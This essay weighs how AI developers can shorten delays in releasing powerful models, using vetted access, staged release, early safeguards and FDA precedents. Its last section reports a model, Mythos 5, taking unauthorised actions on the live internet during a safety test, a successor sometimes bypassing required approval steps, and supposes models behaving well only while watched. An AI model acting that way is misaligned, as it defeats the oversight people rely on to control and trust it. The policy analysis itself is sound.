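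OpenAI accepts only organisations into its general biology programme. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* include naming a person responsible for insider threats and promising to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two routes to OpenAI's specialised biology model, one for organisations with a business agreement and one for laboratories at American universities. A university laboratory in Nairobi would have to use the business route.

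Relying on institutions makes sense in that universities and drug companies already check, train and supervise their staff, and a developer cannot easily judge a stranger's motives from a form. But it also shuts out capable scientists who work alone.

### Do exemptions leak?

A vetted user may turn malicious, or a thief may steal the account. If a developer exempted 50,000 vetted users from its filters and 1 in 25,000 of their accounts led to misuse each year, there would be two incidents a year. Lifting the same filters for 50 million users would lead to 2,000 incidents a year at the same rate. Vetting should also lower the rate, so the real difference would probably be larger.

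Vetted access is therefore much safer than general release, but it adds two incidents compared with exempting nobody. It is risk-superior to full withholding only if it prevents more harm of the same kind than it causes. In cybersecurity it plausibly does, because defenders use the model to repair flaws that criminals would otherwise exploit. An exemption for a cancer researcher does nothing to prevent epidemics, so the developer accepts a small additional danger for better medicine. An exemption for someone developing defences against epidemics could reduce both risks, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme for such users.

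Both developers try to limit misuse. Anthropic requires participants, with some exceptions, to let it retain their data so that it can check for abuse, and it prohibits acts such as extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier. Individuals in OpenAI's programme must have a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Even for vetted security teams, OpenAI blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

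Administrative mistakes can defeat such rules. Anthropic's biological filters missed its own contractors' conversations for about 11 months because an exemption was wider than anyone had intended. Mistakes can also interrupt legitimate access. OpenAI apologised for its error in disrupting some users' access to Blue and invited them to apply again, but did not promise to restore what they had lost.

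### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users or close supervision and expands as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, releasing progressively larger versions over nine months. The US government similarly restored access in stages when it ended its restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that organisations defending critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 before the government lifted its export controls.

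A medical pilot in Utah has unusually clear stages. Since October 5, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Patients get the convenience from the first day, while the state gathers evidence it would otherwise have had to wait for.

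These numbers are large enough to reveal common faults but too small to reliably reveal rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with 1 patient in 20, the first 100 cases would almost certainly reveal it. If it did so with 1 in 1,000, the chance of a mistake would be only about 10 percent among the first 100 patients and 39 percent among the first 500, so more than half the time the state would relax its checks without having seen the problem. That risk is tolerable for acne creams, but a state that wanted to let an AI system prescribe heart drugs would need a much longer first stage.

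A small trial provides even less information about catastrophic misuse. If one user in 10 million would use a model to start an epidemic, a trial with 10,000 users will almost certainly include no such user. A developer could reasonably use the trial to look for unreliable answers or weak filters, but would need other evidence to assess the risk of an epidemic.

### Building safeguards early

All these methods shorten the wait for some users. Finishing the safeguards before the model could end it for everyone.

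Suppose a new filter takes five months to build. Users wait five months if the developer starts building it after tests show that a finished model needs it, but they don't wait at all if the developer starts five months before the model is ready. The filter may turn out to be unnecessary, but even with a 50 percent chance of needing it, starting early shortens the delay by an average of two and a half months. At 1,000 deaths per month of delay, the middle estimate used earlier, this would save an average of 2,500 lives and require only some engineers' time.

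Anthropic had new protections against biological weapons ready when it launched the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the public got the model without waiting for them. The protections included filters that might not have been necessary, and these caused some false alarms for users.

With Mythos Preview, by contrast, the model was ready before its safeguards. A cyberattack threshold set a year earlier might have shortened the public's wait, if it had led Anthropic to start on the filters sooner. Critics usually see more thresholds as a source of delay.

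Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and safeguards, and grades its own progress. The goals are not firm commitments, but the company says it will try not to weaken them just because it has missed them. A roadmap helps most with dangers a developer can foresee. A filter built for last year's model may also work less well on a stronger one, so starting early does not guarantee that safeguards will be ready.

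### What drug regulators learned about speed

In response to complaints about the drug lag, regulators adopted several ways to get medicines to patients sooner, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Expanded access resembles an exemption for vetted users. It lets a doctor ask the FDA for permission to give an unapproved drug to a seriously ill patient who has no good alternative and cannot join a trial. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, reported in *Investigational New Drugs* (2017) that the FDA allowed 99 percent of almost 5,800 such requests from 2012 to 2015 and usually answered emergency requests within hours.

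When a patient seeks an unapproved drug, the main obstacle is often the manufacturer, since the FDA cannot make a company supply it. An AI developer can likewise refuse to exempt a biologist from its model's restrictions. But unlike a patient taking a drug, a biologist who misuses a model endangers people who did not consent to the risk. That justifies stricter vetting than a doctor's request provides.

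Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, goes further. The agency approves a drug on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, and the manufacturer must then run trials to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (Beaver et al., 2018) reviewed 93 such approvals of cancer treatments. Later trials had confirmed the benefit of 51, after a median of 3.4 years, and patients could use those treatments in the meantime. Five approvals had been withdrawn, and the other 37 had not yet been confirmed.

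A later study, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), was less encouraging. It followed 46 approvals for more than five years. Trials showed that 20 of them helped patients live longer or better. The FDA still converted 29 to full approval, while 10 were withdrawn and 7 remained unresolved.

Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A large trial showed in 2019 that the drug did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require a company to begin the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval.

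An AI developer could borrow this method by releasing a model provisionally while longer tests continue. It would have an advantage over the FDA, because it can switch off a model within hours if the model runs on its own computers. But the early evidence must predict the harm that matters. A filter that blocks a standard list of attacks may still fail against real criminals, just as a drug that shrinks tumours sometimes fails to prolong survival.

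### Deadlines

Congress also gave the FDA deadlines in a 1992 law. Drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications within a set time. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 percent of those approved in the eight years before the law to 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after it.

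In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the law was to blame for all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons. By this estimate the law did much more good than harm, but it was not strictly a risk-superior option, because slower review might have prevented some of the harm from the withdrawn drugs.

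The deadlines themselves seem to have caused some safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the final two months as for drugs approved at other times. There were few withdrawals, so that figure is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. A 2012 analysis by Carpenter and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

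The money for reviewers probably mattered as much as the deadlines. A developer that promises to end every delay within 60 days without hiring more testers would be copying only the deadlines from the American system, which are the riskier part.

### Putting the cost of waiting on the record

Changes in procedure could keep a delay from continuing after the reasons for it no longer apply, but they would not make any model safer. No leading developer has adopted all four of the changes below, though Anthropic has taken partial steps towards them.

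| Procedure | Nearest current practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an estimate of the cost of each delay | Anthropic's determination of whether benefits justify risks | Any estimate of what people lose by waiting |
| Name the evidence that would end the delay | Anthropic's demand for a "strong argument" that risk is contained | A test that outsiders could apply |
| Set a date for review | Anthropic's plan to judge its progress in January before pretraining | A general rule covering withheld models |
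| Have outsiders check both sides | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk estimates | A check on the benefits |

A useful notice could be short. For example, a developer might announce that it is withholding a model because testers got past its filters in 12 percent of attempts, and that it will release the model once two outside teams each succeed in fewer than 2 percent. It would estimate that the delay will lead to 200 to 2,000 deaths a month, name an older model people can use instead, and promise to review the decision in six weeks. After release, researchers could compare the estimate with what users actually gained, which should improve the developer's next estimate.

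The estimate of harm from delay would be the easiest part to abuse, because a high number of estimated deaths would put pressure on the company's safety staff. Publishing the assumptions with the total would help, since outsiders could then see whether the company had, for instance, counted every patient the model might treat or only those an older model would fail.

If the developer specifies in advance what evidence it will require, its staff may train a filter just to pass that test. The developer can reduce this problem by committing to a standard and letting outsiders choose the attacks. It might also have to keep some details secret if describing a weakness would help someone exploit it.

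When a delay reaches its review date, it is safer to continue the delay unless somebody ends it than to put the model on sale unless somebody objects. A tired reviewer with incomplete results may fail to object and let the model through. The company would still have to explain a continued delay on the review date, which prevents it from forgetting about the people who are waiting.

Outside checks of the benefits would require little change to Anthropic's review process. The company already allows different reviewers to examine different parts of a Risk Report according to their expertise, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It would only have to ask reviewers about benefits as well. A health economist could review the part on benefits while METR examined the dangers. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and the same rule should apply to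 anyone who estimates the benefits of its models.

### When the model itself is the danger

Vetting establishes that a user is trustworthy, but it doesn't protect against an untrustworthy model. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find.

Misuse filters have the same limitation, because they screen for dangerous requests and a misbehaving model may do harm while carrying out a harmless one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task, but still sometimes bypassed required approval steps. The company also acknowledged that its automated tests gave it less insight into very long tasks and several models working together.

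Releasing such a model in stages would limit the number of copies at first. But a model that recognises tests might also recognise a trial period and behave well until the checks loosened. Early access could even increase the risk, because the vetted users who get a powerful model first include companies that run banks, networks and power grids, where a model acting on its own could do the most damage.
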